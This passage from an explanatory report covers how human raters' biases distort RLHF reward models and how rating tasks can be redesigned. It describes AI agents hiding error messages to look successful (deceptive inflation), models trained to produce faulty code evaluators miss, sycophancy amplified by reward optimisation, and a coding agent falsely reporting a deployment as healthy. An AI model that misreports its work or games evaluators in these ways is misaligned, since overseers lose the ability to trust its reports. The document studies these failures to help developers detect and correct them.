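The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. Crowdworkers reported over half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The researchers concede that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased, and they excluded refusals, which were much more common among the cautious answers. Even so, the gap is too wide for a few disputed facts to explain.

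Simple inattention doesn't explain it well either. In another part of the study, some answers belonged to a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated over 97% of these below the answer beside them. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people formed a first impression of the whole answer and let it influence the individual checks. Agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which they describe as good, so the usual quality check would not have revealed a problem.

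A separate group of crowdworkers rated how assertive the answers were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. People therefore tended to give higher scores to answers in the same assertive style that hid errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. It suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies, but offers no new measurement of how often the error occurs.

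### Style as a reminder of an old verdict

Hosking and colleagues showed that tone affects which errors people notice, but not why. One possible explanation is carry-over. Most confident answers a rater has seen were probably right, so when a new confident answer resembles them, the rater judges it right too. In the memory models, an error would barely reduce this resemblance, because tone affects every sentence while a wrong date changes a single detail.

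This is an interpretation, because the experiment varied the style of the answers and not what raters had seen earlier. People may treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, as they do with human speakers. Cautious wording may also show raters which claims are doubtful, making those claims easier to check. Confirmation bias is another possible explanation.

An experiment could separate carry-over from the other explanations. One group of raters would first rate correct assertive answers, and the other correct cautious answers. Both groups would then rate the same assertive answers containing errors. If confidence is persuasive in itself, the groups should miss about the same number of errors, but if raters carry over a verdict, the group that started with assertive answers should miss more. A null result would not rule out representativeness, because all the raters will have seen confident,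 correct answers long before the experiment.

For a coding agent, the equivalent of an assertive tone might be tidy code, a passing test or the word "healthy" in a report. No study here measured whether these signs also hide errors from raters. They would suit the test because a developer can keep the style constant and change one fact. Models trained to win approval may learn to produce these signs whether or not the work is sound.

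### Directly shown, indirectly supported and untested

The table sorts the main claims by how well studies of AI raters support them.

| Claim about people who rate AI | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same person can give identical content very different ratings | Directly shown | How common this is |
| A video of the system shown beforehand can change preferences | Directly shown | No significant difference from showing no video |
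| A reference answer with a score moves ratings towards that score | Directly shown | The text and the number appeared together |
| Assertive wording makes people miss more factual errors | Directly shown | The cause |
| People give look-alike cases the earlier verdict | Indirectly supported, by some experiments on doctors and by the similar ratings for unequal harms | No test that varied the earlier case |
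| A familiar style brings back an old verdict | Indirectly supported, by the effect of assertive wording | Other explanations fit equally well |
| Good reasoners rate more reliably | Indirectly supported, by ten people | Sample size, and a task much like the reasoning test |
| Strain at work changes what raters prefer | Untested | Any data from raters |
| Removing inconsistent raters leaves more carry-over error | Untested | A consistency check that includes look-alikes |

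The size of the carry-over effect in AI raters is also unknown, and a developer can't take it from the medical experiments, where it ranged from zero to 23 points. A company that shows each rater the cases in a random order and records that order can make a first estimate from its existing data. For any look-alike with a known answer, it can compare raters who had already seen the matching case with those who hadn't. The comparison should allow for how far into the session each rater was, because those who had already seen the matching case will tend to be more tired.

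## Work out what the repeated error does to the trained model

Whether a carry-over error damages a trained model depends first on how many raters make it, then on how often the model produces look-alike cases and how strongly training favours high scores. A developer can estimate all three and use simple arithmetic to predict the effect.

### Random errors shrink the reward gap and shared errors can reverse it

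Suppose raters choose the correct log-deleting script over the faulty one 90% of the time. With β at 1, the preference formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in favour of the correct script. Suppose a software bug then flips 30% of the labels at random. The correct script still wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the comparisons, and the learned gap is ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. This gap is too small but has the right sign, as it would for any flip rate below 50%.

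If 70% of raters prefer the faulty script, as in the earlier example of systematic error, the learned gap converges to ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. More labels only narrow the margin of error around this wrong number, from about ±0.43 with 100 comparisons to about ±0.04 with 10,000.

Majority voting has the same problem. The table shows how often the majority picks the correct script.

| Independent raters | 30% of labels flip at random | 70% of raters prefer the faulty script |
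|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 30% |
| 5 | 78% | 16% |
| 25 | 95% | 2% |

In the last column, a majority of 25 raters is wrong about 98% of the time, even though none of them sees another's vote.

A figure of 70% is probably rare. The largest carry-over effect in the experiments on doctors was 23 percentage points, and a more typical positive result was 18. If 90% of raters would otherwise get a comparison right, an 18-point drop leaves 72%, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.94. If only 60% would get it right, the same drop leaves 42%, and the gap goes from +0.41 to −0.32. Carry-over is therefore most likely to reverse the reward in cases that raters already found hard.

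The reward gap between a correct script and a faulty one can have the right sign and still be too small, because a reward model scores the whole answer, including any style that raters like. If tidy comments add one point, a correct but untidy script will outscore a tidy faulty one when the gap is 2.20, but not when it is 0.94.

### Selecting for high scores makes rare flaws common

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, where a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 2% of the model's outputs are flawed look-alikes, and the reward model gives these the top score. The chance that at least one appears among n answers, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The developer would end up with a flawed answer 28% of the time with the best of 16 and 73% of the time with the best of 64, even though the reward model is wrong about only 2% of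 outputs.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(kr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and k is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. (k is β in their paper, but it is not the rationality parameter.) If the flawed look-alikes score 0.85 higher than everything else, their share of the output rises from 2% to 4.5% when k is 1, 21% when k is 3 and 59% when k is 5.

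Shapira and colleagues prove that a flaw becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(kr) is higher among flawed answers than among sound ones, where r is an answer's reward and k is the strength of the pressure toward high reward. When the pressure is weak, this means the flaw becomes more common if flawed answers have the higher average reward. When it is strong, the highest rewards matter most, so the effect can reverse.

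Suppose every sound answer scores 0, while 90% of flawed answers score −1 and the other 10% score +3. The average flawed answer then scores −0.6. When k is 0.1, training makes flawed answers slightly rarer. But when k is 1, their share rises from 2% to 4.6%, because the few that the reward model wrongly scores +3 outweigh the rest. A developer who compared only average scores would expect flawed answers to become rarer.

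Training of this kind can only amplify what the model already produces. If one output in 10,000 is a flawed look-alike, the output rated best out of 64 is flawed 0.6% of the time. Developers should therefore measure how often a model produces such outputs before training, as well as how raters judge them.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. As they increased n in best-of-n, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others.

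The experiment shows that the reward model's errors predict which way behaviour changes. It did not vary the raters, so the claim that the errors come from the raters depends on a theorem. That theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to match people's choices.

The theorem also shows that counting votes can mislead. The gap in average reward depends on the average *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of votes for the flawed answer to votes for the sound one. Suppose raters choose the flawed answer 65% of the time in four out of five kinds of comparison, and 5% of the time in the fifth. They choose it 53% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so sound answers get a higher average reward. A few flaws that nearly everyone spots can thus offset many that most people miss, at least under weak pressure.

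### An agent can gain by looking better than it is

The imaginary assistant that hid an error message while installing CUDA comes from a paper by Lang and colleagues, who prove more generally what happens when training rewards how good the work looks. They compare an agent's true value, averaged over its runs, with its apparent value, the average of what the evaluator believes the runs are worth. The evaluator overestimates some runs and underestimates others, so

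apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Now take the agent with the highest possible true value and the agent with the highest possible apparent value, and suppose that neither is best by both standards. The second agent looks better and is worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which leaves two possibilities, and both can happen at once:

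- **Deceptive inflation.** The evaluator overestimates the second agent more, and the agent looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification.** The evaluator underestimates the second agent less, but the agent does worse work in order to achieve this. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

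Neither requires an intention to deceive. The proof assumes that the same run always looks the same to the evaluator and that training finds the best agent for the learned reward. Actual training only approximates this.

Lang and colleagues simulated the CUDA installation and a second task, installing the Python package NumPy. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can switch on detailed messages to prove that the installation worked, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. The researchers trained one agent in the usual way and another with a method that took into account what the simulated evaluator could see and what it believed.

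| What the evaluator believes when the log is silent | Usual training | Training that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides the errors | Hides the errors |
| CUDA: 90% chance of a hidden failure | Attempts an installation it should skip | Skips it, which is best |
| NumPy: 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips the installation | Installs quietly, which is best |
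| NumPy: 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs with a cluttered log | Installs quietly, which is best |

The usual method failed all four times. In the NumPy case, training with a trusting evaluator produced an agent that did nothing and received credit for it, while training with a suspicious evaluator produced one that gave unnecessary proof. So telling evaluators to be more sceptical may only replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

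The other method failed in the first row because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore don't show how much they would object to switching the messages off. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the method's three successes to luck. The method also relied on exact knowledge of the simulated evaluator's beliefs, which no developer has for a real person.

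Their paper is about evaluators who can't see everything, but the equation holds whatever causes the wrong score. If evaluators approve every deployment that shows a healthy status, even when the version identifier is on their screen, a coding agent can score well without deploying the new version.

### Rare cases with biased feedback

Look-alike cases may make up a small part of the training data, so a developer might ask how many labels it takes to deal with them. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, offers a theorem about this. It makes the following assumptions:

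1. A share α of all cases are "hard", and feedback on them is biased.
2. There are two possible versions of the truth, which differ only on the hard cases. The developer doesn't know which is correct.
3. On a hard case, the probability that a label favours the better option is ½ + ε in one version and ½ − ε in the other.
4. On all other cases, labels are coin flips and say nothing about which version is correct.

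If a developer who picks the wrong version loses γ on average, then after n comparisons

expected loss ≥ (γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and κ is about 8ε² for small ε. The bound applies to whichever version is worse for the developer's method.

Suppose 1% of cases are hard and ε is 0.2, so labels favour the better option either 70% or 30% of the time. Reducing the expected loss to 1% of γ takes at least 950 comparisons. If only 0.1% of cases are hard, it takes at least 9,500. This bound falls towards zero as n grows, although the paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins".

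Gaikwad then supposes that the developer has a way to recognise the hard cases. They can skip the rest, label T hard cases and go with the majority, where

T = ln(γ/η) / (2ε²)

and η is the loss the developer is willing to accept. With the same numbers, T is 58. The developer still has to look through about 5,800 cases to find 58 hard ones, but doesn't have to label the others. If the method of recognising them misses half, the search takes twice as long.

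This second result has a problem. Suppose raters compare two scripts, and 70% of the votes go to script A. This could happen because A is better and raters favour the better script 70% of the time, or because script B is better and raters favour the better script only 30% of the time. The developer can't work out from the labels which script is better, however many they collect, even if they know exactly which cases are hard. The first bound is still true, but far too optimistic.

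The procedure works if someone can check whether each label was right. A developer with trusted answers for 58 look-alike cases could find out whether raters are right more often than wrong, with at most a 1% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. Knowing which cases are hard shows the developer where to spend money on checking.

### An experiment in which training misled people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on imperfect feedback makes people worse at judging it. The study used two small, now-obsolete models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

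For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot site. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they imitated this shortcut by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

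The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers within three minutes and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes. Training barely changed the correctness of the answers and programs, but it did change the evaluators' judgements of them.

| Task | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
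| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

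Many of the faulty programs now passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and their structure was harder to follow. Training had made faulty programs harder to recognise, which is how a model could produce look-alike cases. However, the experiment did not vary what evaluators had seen earlier, so it didn't test for carry-over.

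### The failed replication and the reply

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward model never received the passage, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

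They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Correct answers were now both possible and rewarded, and the model learned to give them more often. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%.

It is less clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So cutting the passages explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but doesn't fully explain the original result. The researchers also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

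The original researchers responded in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They wrote that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. That situation is realistic, since their own evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. But their paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention that the passages were missing, so readers couldn't judge how far the result applied.

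Nobody has tried to replicate the programming result, which is the main reason it has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The study is reasonable evidence that training a model on judgements made with a shortcut can produce work that the shortcut misjudges, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens with current models.

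### Do models learn their raters' errors faithfully?

Researchers disagree about how much these repeated rating errors matter for more capable systems. *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. In item 20, he argues that people giving feedback make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that the best prediction of a rater's answer includes the rater's mistakes. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would give the highest scores to whatever causes those mistakes, and Yudkowsky believes that perfectly maximising such scores would kill the raters. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* starts with a reader of the list asking for help understanding this item.

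Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. But if one wrong label becomes as common as the correct one, accuracy falls to about half. This weakens the argument that networks cope well with bad labels, so biased ratings should make a system a little worse rather than deadly.

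Both positions imply that a network learns the most common label, but they differ on how much damage follows when that label is wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a test on a random sample, like the evidence from digits, will show a loss of only about two points. Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that searches for high scores, and in the best-of-64 calculation the same 2% leads to a flawed answer 73% of the time.

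| Condition | The damage is probably modest if... | The damage is probably serious if... |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdicts on look-alikes | Most are right | Most are wrong |
| Pattern of mistakes | Each mistake is peculiar to one case | One visible sign, such as a confident tone, predicts many of them |
| Flawed outputs before training | The model almost never produces them | The model produces them regularly |
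| Pressure towards high scores | Weak | Strong |
| Correct answers | The model can find them, and they score well | The model can't find them, or they score no better |
| Checks on the result | Someone compares it with the facts | The same kind of rater judges it again |

The fatal outcome requires perfect learning and perfect maximisation, and no experiment here comes close to either. The sycophancy results support the weaker claim that a predictable error in the reward grows under optimisation pressure.

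There is also evidence that reward models don't learn every error in their data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a public reward model trained on about 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. In 26% of the pairs, the trained model still scored the answer that people had rejected higher than the one they had chosen. GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs and agreed with the human label on 86% of those where the reward model agreed with people both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed both times.

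Some of those human labels were probably mistakes that the reward model did not learn, though the two AI models may also make the same mistakes. The reward model had only 435 million parameters, and a larger one might fit more of the labels, including the wrong ones.

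## Change the rating task so that differences are noticed

Reward models may be unaffected by some of their raters' mistakes, but a developer can't count on that, so it is better to prevent them. Some remedies require raters to learn something or take longer, while others only change what is on the screen. Most of the evidence comes from doctors and fact-checkers rather than from tests of carry-over in people who rate AI output.

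### Teach the features that tell cases apart

Courses that teach doctors about bias made them more aware of biases but didn't reduce their diagnostic errors, according to *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. The researchers in this 2020 trial instead taught the specific findings that separate a disease from others that look like it.

The participants were 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each spent two hours on written cases involving either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. They wrote down the most likely diagnosis for each case, then turned the page to a table of alternatives and followed five steps:

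1. List the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that count against it, and those that should be there but are missing.
2. Do the same for each alternative.
3. Rate how likely each diagnosis is.
4. Underline findings that fit several of the diagnoses and circle those that fit only one.
5. List the discriminating features.

They then received the same tables as completed by four specialists, and marked the discriminating features they had missed.

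A week later, each resident read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, mixed in with four unrelated cases. They then diagnosed six new patients. Three of these resembled the bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but none had either. Forty-four residents had practised the group of diseases that resembled the case they had just read, and the other 47 had practised the other group.

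| | Had practised the look-alike diseases | Had practised the other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the three look-alikes | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy on the three other cases | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Look-alikes that received the earlier diagnosis | 10% | 20% |

A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on look-alikes runs from 0.05 to 0.27, so the real benefit may be small.

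The training made no significant difference on the other cases (0.05). But the residents in the right-hand column had practised exactly those diseases, so the second row doesn't compare trained residents with untrained ones. Practice therefore raised accuracy by 0.16 after a misleading case and by at most a few points without one. This suggests that the exercise protected residents from the earlier case's influence rather than simply making them better at diagnosis, though 91 people are too few to be sure.

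The protection was limited. Even residents who had practised the right diseases scored only 0.40 on the look-alikes, though the cases were deliberately difficult. Practising on jaundice didn't protect anyone from a misleading case of bowel disease, so each group of look-alikes needs its own exercise. The researchers tested the effect only once, after a week, and they expect people would need repeated sessions.

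A similar exercise for raters of coding agents could start with a report that a service is healthy and two possible explanations, either that the new version is running or that the old one is. The rater underlines evidence that fits both explanations, such as the healthy status, and circles evidence that fits only one, such as the version identifier. For 50 raters, a two-hour exercise takes 100 paid hours, plus the time experts spend preparing the cases. That is reasonable for a pair of situations that comes up in thousands of ratings, but not for one that comes up twice a month.

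### Ask for a structured second reading

Structured re-reading needs less preparation, because the same instructions work for any case. The evaluator gives a first answer, then goes back through the evidence for and against it. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, the 2010 experiment with look-alike diseases, found that re-reading raised second-year residents' average score from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4. First-year residents' average went from 2.03 to 2.31.

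The first-years had shown no sign of the bias, yet they gained 0.28 points after re-reading. Re-reading may have helped the second-years about as much apart from any effect on the bias, in which case only 0.20 of their 0.48-point gain would come from correcting it.

AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* describes an editorial in which Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that the researchers hadn't considered the extra time that reflection takes. That time is a drawback, and it could also explain the change in scores. The same residents were scored before and after reflecting, so we can't tell whether the structure helped or whether any second look would have done as well.

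More time alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. Staal and colleagues found that residents took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. People spend longer on cases they find hard, so this doesn't prove that slowing down is useless. But developers shouldn't expect much from imposing a minimum time per item.

Structured reflection doesn't always help either. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose cases either by first impression or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version improved accuracy. Perhaps the students didn't know enough medicine to notice anything new on a second reading. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a review of teaching methods, reports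 that reflection didn't always correct the misdiagnoses in Li and colleagues' dengue experiment.

People don't seem to adopt the habit on their own either. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, doctors training in general practice studied examples of the procedure and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, they spent no more time on new cases than a control group and were no more accurate. A developer who wants raters to re-read should therefore build the step into the task instead of covering it in the initial training.

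The second reading can be limited to items that contain a sign from the list of confusable situations, such as a passing start-up test. If each second reading takes two minutes and only 50 of 1,000 items contain such a sign, this reduces the rereading time from 33 hours to 100 minutes.

### Research can strengthen a wrong first impression

A second reading helps only if people look for evidence against their first answer. Recchia and colleagues studied how non-experts check answers from an AI that they know is usually right. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted its answer would score 75%.

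In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments. The difference was not significant, and neither group did better than the model alone. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Offering a £6 bonus made no significant difference.

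People had far more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

| | With research questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer after research, when it was right | Rose | Rose |
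| Confidence in the AI's answer after research, when it was wrong | Rose | Rose |

The last row is the most worrying. One participant became more sure of a wrong answer because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence when you don't know where to look, and the research questions often didn't help. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

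Both main groups in the second experiment saw the AI's answer before doing any research, so comparing the groups doesn't show how much the answer influenced them. The models are also several generations old. But the result is a reason to worry about carry-over, because a rater who remembers approving a similar script also starts with an answer in mind. Telling this rater to check more thoroughly may make them more confident when they approve the new script.

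Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either the AI or people alone. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest, which wouldn't help with a model that knows more than they do. Anyone testing a remedy should therefore check that it beats accepting all of the AI's answers.

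### Show evidence without a verdict

Many developers now give raters an AI assistant. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an assistant's output to show raters.

Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Each of ten groups, with about 72 people per group, saw a different selection of this material or none of it. The researchers concentrated on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, because people were more accurate than the assistant on those.

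| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 69.3% | | |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | Better than no assistance | No significant change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | No significant change | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing sets of arguments | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

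Quotations helped raters and did not mislead them when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but raters also followed the AI when it was wrong. The last row is also a reason not to expect too much from showing arguments for both sides, although this version put a lot of text on the screen, which raters may have ignored.

The biggest gain came from dividing the work between the AI and people. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and the majority vote of unassisted people was correct for 80.6%. Letting people decide the 280 uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving them quotations raised it to 91.3%. Both of these combined figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the cut-off for "uncertain". The round with quotations was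 also open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised individual accuracy without assistance from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. A developer who introduces an assistant for new raters should test it again once they have experience. Developers can also have raters record their own view before they see the AI's, which has reduced over-reliance in some studies but not in all.

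If raters see only the cases the AI is unsure about, they may miss look-alike cases in particular, because a healthy status can fool the AI too and make it confidently wrong. The developer should also send raters a random sample of the cases the AI is confident about.

### Treat the rating task as a survey

Survey researchers have long known that wording, order and answer options affect what people say. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research and falls short of that field's standards. They focus on how developers select and instruct raters. The weaknesses they identify include poor *construct validity* (whether a question measures what it is supposed to) and a failure to define which population the raters represent. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it shows where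 safeguards are missing but not how much they would help.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides experimental support for the general point. Changes to the interface and to people's training altered the preferences they expressed, even though the rewards behind the choices stayed the same.

Construct validity is easy to overlook in a rating task. "Approve this work?" could mean that the code is well written, that the fix is correct, or that users now have the fix. A rater who answers the first question may correctly approve a deployment that another rater correctly rejects. The remedy is to ask about each fact separately. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several other checks, borrowed mostly from surveys:

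| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Repeat items in a later session | Verdicts with no stable opinion behind them |
| Ask the same thing in different words | Opinions that people form on the spot |
| Randomise the order | Raters who settle for the first acceptable answer |
| Ask several questions about each quality | Raters who understand the quality differently |

These checks detect carry-over only if the items include look-alikes, but they can still show how noisy the ratings are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. "Slightly better" judgements were less consistent than "much better" ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This gives cleaner data, but a developer who did the same with training data might throw out the cases where the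 judgement depends on one small detail.

Randomising the order takes little effort. In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026), the survey software shuffled the answer options for each of 294 participants, then put them back into a standard order in the stored data. A developer should also store the order each rater saw.

But random order does little to prevent carry-over when a batch contains many sound deployments. Suppose a matching earlier case makes raters 18 percentage points more likely to approve a look-alike. If a batch contains one sound deployment and one look-alike, a random order puts the sound one first for half of the raters, and the average shift is 9 points. With k sound deployments in the batch, the chance that at least one comes before the look-alike is k/(k + 1). With five, that is 83%, and the average shift is 15 points. Most of the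 work raters see is sound, so nearly all of them will see a matching case before the look-alike, whatever the order.

### A rating screen for a coding agent, rewritten

Suppose an agent fixes a crash that occurred when users imported dates, then reports that the new version is "deployed and healthy". The fix is in version 7c02, but the service is still running version a91f. On the original screen, the rater can find this out only by opening the health check output.

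| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top line | "Deployed and healthy" | Version with the fix: 7c02. Version running now: a91f |
| Agent's report | At the top | Below the evidence |
| Comparison | None | Another deployment beside this one, with the same facts lined up |
| Question | Approve or reject? | Which version is running? What differs between the two deployments? Then approve, reject or can't tell |
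| Order of items | The same for everyone | Random for each rater, with a record of the order |

The running version comes from the service itself, because an agent that is wrong about the deployment may also be wrong about the version. The screen shows both identifiers and leaves out any green tick or AI verdict, in line with Jain and colleagues' findings. In practice, software should compare the two identifiers and send the work back automatically if they differ. Raters' time is better spent on facts that need judgement, such as whether a test with an imitation service leaves out the part most likely to fail. The same layout works for those facts.

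The second deployment's report is also "deployed and healthy", but its two identifiers match, which makes the mismatch in the first easier to spot. The screen shouldn't show the second deployment's verdict, because a visible score could pull the new rating towards it, as the reference score did in Santhanam and colleagues' experiment. If every pair contained one good and one bad deployment, raters would soon learn to look for the odd one out. Some pairs should therefore contain two sound deployments or two faulty ones, and some should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the server name. The left-right order should also be random.

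The "can't tell" option is for cases where the evidence is missing. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say they don't know. Without that option, a rater who can't see which version is running has to guess, and will probably guess the usual verdict.

If the new screen adds 30 seconds per item, rating 1,000 items takes about eight more hours. Raters may also stop looking for faults that the top line doesn't mention. This would be harder to notice than the extra time, so a trial should include some unfamiliar faults, such as code that is deployed correctly but corrupts the imported dates, to check whether raters miss more of them than before.

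To test the new screen, the developer can run the crossover experiment with half of the raters on each version. If carry-over is 18 points on the old screen and 6 on the new one, the redesign has removed two thirds of it. Because the test compares two differences, detecting a reduction of a given size takes roughly four times as many judgements in total as detecting carry-over of that size.

### Which remedy suits which cause

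The table sorts the remedies by the three causes of confusion, and its last column gives the main reason for caution.

| Cause of the confusion | Remedy | What it asks of the evaluator | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical evidence | Display the missing fact from an independent source | Read one more line | Thick white lines let evaluators judge depth in the robot-hand example | Someone has to identify and collect the fact |
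| Identical evidence | Add a "can't tell" option | Admit uncertainty | Survey answers change when people have this option | Items without a verdict need further work |
| Missing knowledge | Compare-and-contrast practice | Two hours for each group of look-alikes | 0.40 against 0.24 in one trial with residents | Accuracy stayed low, and the effect may fade |
| Missing knowledge | AI-selected quotations without a verdict | Read and weigh them | 73.3% against 69.3% in fact-checking | The benefit disappeared with practice |
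| Remembered case | Compare-and-contrast practice | As above | The earlier diagnosis came up half as often | Covers only the pairs that people practise |
| Remembered case | Put look-alikes side by side | Name the difference | Untested with AI raters | Raters may overlook other faults |
| Remembered case | Structured re-reading | A second pass through the evidence | 2.03 against 1.55 for second-year residents, but no effect in 186 students | Extra time, which may itself explain the gain |
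| Remembered case | Random order | Nothing | Follows from arithmetic | Barely reduces the error when most items are sound |

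## Correct for the bias when training on the feedback

A better rating screen helps only with new ratings. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons from the old screen can discard them, use them as they are, or correct for the raters' errors during training. Correcting for the errors requires some idea of which choices are wrong or how the errors arose.

### Give suspect choices less weight

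Horter and colleagues keep the usual preference formula but give each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. θ (theta) is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and k was 30, which makes the formula work almost like a switch:

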